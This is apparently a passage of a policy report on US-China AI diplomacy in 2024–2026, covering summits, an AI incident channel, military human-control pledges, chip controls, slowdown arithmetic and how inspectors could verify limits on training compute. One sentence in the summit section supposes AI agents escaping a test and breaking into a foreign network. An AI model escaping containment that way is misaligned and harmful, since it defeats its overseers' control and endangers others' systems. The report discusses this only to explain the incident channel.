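Release dates can make the rivalry between countries look more important than it is. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, but training a frontier model takes much longer than three days. At most, a Chinese release can affect when an American company launches a model it has already built.

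National rivalry has more influence where companies need something from the government, such as building permits or lighter regulation. Both can speed up AI development, although a faster permit would be of little use to a company with no customers. If American politicians stopped talking about a race with China, the companies would probably keep most of their spending plans but lose one of their best arguments against safety rules.

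## Talks and proposals for restraint

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI repeatedly since 2024, but they have not agreed to limit the models that either country may train. Their clearest agreement concerns nuclear weapons, and most of their later agreements are promises to hold more talks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

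In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and both governments published the commitment. Neither had shown any wish to let AI launch its missiles, so the commitment was easy to make. AI could still influence the decision by supplying the warnings and analysis behind it. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders in a crisis could rely too heavily on an AI system's judgement, and that an adversary could manipulate the system.

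### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and both governments adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Fudan University (2026) says the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) is less positive and finds "few major new deals" of any kind.

The Washington summit in September produced more on AI. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network. If the company had told Washington, American officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

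*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. It may not have met on time. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in November that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal.

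Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would cover or when the governments would negotiate them. Trump had just told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though a deal between two countries might not count as globalist.

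Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a second agreement from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control," as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was a proposal from Xi to Trump, and it did not mention the armed forces.

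| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | In the official readout | In the official readout | No |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Announced | Announced | Only partly, since its messages would probably be secret |
| Talks on AI, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Yes, if the two sides announce their meetings |
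| AI guardrails, November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Xi's general call for human control | No, because neither side has published terms |
| Humans involved in major military actions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Xi's general call for human control | No |

None of these commitments is legally binding, and the military one is also vague. Bessent spoke at one point of "any" military decision and at another of "major" operations, and the second wording would leave out most uses of AI in war. "Involved" could also mean very little. If software proposed 200 targets an hour, an officer approving each one would have 18 seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,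 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### Chip controls in the negotiations

Washington has already traded some technology restrictions for Chinese minerals, so it could in principle trade others for limits on AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, Trump put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited by CNA. He also suggested in a Fox News interview that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

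Chips are a weak offer while Beijing is turning them away. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory would probably be worth more to Beijing, because Chinese factories cannot yet replace them. Congress may take that option away from Trump through the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking machines by law. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits were probably "a pretty big red line for China."

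The controls also make each side doubt the other's motives. The rule against renting American chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Guo said the Chinese saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom they could talk to. When news of the planned AI talks emerged in July, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). On the American side, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

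Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage AI's risks with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). This fits what American officials say. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins." Beijing has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place, unless it gets something in return or comes to fear the technology more than American dominance.

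### Slowing down without an agreement

Some Americans want to slow AI development before any deal with China. Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared his essay and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development.

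The usual objection is that China would catch up. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Suppose China keeps its normal pace while American companies slow to a fraction *r* of theirs:

months until China catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − r)

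With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop completely for seven months before China caught up. They could work at half speed for 14 months, or at three-quarters speed for 28. These periods could be longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if Americans slowed down. They could also be shorter, because a slowdown might persuade Beijing that it could win a race it had not thought worth entering.

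The chip controls that Amodei supports would lengthen the American lead, but they also add to the mistrust that makes his third step, international cooperation, harder. He could reply that China will negotiate more seriously if it has no hope of winning, but the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is a reason not to rely on that.

Rendall and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They say the United States should therefore avoid provoking a race and improve safety both on its own and through cooperation. This argument is more persuasive for a modest slowdown than for a long pause, because Chinese companies would keep improving their models for commercial reasons even if their government had no interest in AGI.

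### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A longer slowdown would need an agreement that each side could check. Chips are the obvious thing to inspect, because a large training run needs thousands of them. The number required to break a limit within a given time is:

chips needed = limit on operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the AI Diffusion Rule used for model weights. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a cheater would need about 7,900 of them for a year:

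10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 7,900

That is a very small share of the 4.6 million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected China to have in 2026. Inspectors who found 99.8% of them could still miss enough for a banned run. The hidden cluster would draw only about 11 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary factories. A limit ten times as high would be much easier to enforce, because breaking it would take about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts. But it would also permit much more powerful models, and better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit over time.

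Inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. They would also track new chips from the factory, to keep a developer from training on unregistered ones.

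The method works best for the initial training on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning is harder to police because it looks much like serving customers. An agreement might therefore have to cover inference too, which would let inspectors see far more of each company's business.

American chip controls could help with this inspection or undermine it. Licences create records of who bought which chips, and location checks could show whether the chips had moved. But the controls encourage smuggling, which hides chips from any register. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, which would be enough for about 80 banned runs a year. Huawei's chips are outside the American licensing system, so Beijing would have to open the records of its own factories. It would also have to trust the recording device, and in 2025 it accused Nvidia of selling chips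 with security flaws.

### What missile inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a useful comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of the missiles and their locations, and sent inspectors to check the lists and watch the destruction. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

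Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors X-rayed the canisters leaving the factory.

Inspectors could count AI chips at the factory gate in much the same way, since few factories make good ones. But the count would not show how the chips were used later. Unlike an SS-25, which remained the same type of missile after it left Votkinsk, a chip can serve customers in the morning and take part in a banned training run in the afternoon. The treaty also banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one proved a violation, but finding a chip would not, because a limit on training would leave millions of them in lawful use.

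The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty no longer gave either side a routine way to inspect the weapon. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would need permanent inspections, because AI changes much faster than missiles do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself could help monitor arms-control agreements, but each government would first have to trust an AI system that the other might have built or tampered with.

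### Miami and the January deadlines

The next chance to put the guardrails in writing is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump says Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Washington had cut back the agenda by July, and sources described the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two leaders (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). The German investors' article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as the main topics.

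Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting. China's suspension of an extra 24% tariff on American goods expires on 10 January 2027, and its pauses on mineral controls also end that month. The leaders also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that time to preserve the detente is running out. He expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January, with China turning again to rare-earth restrictions.
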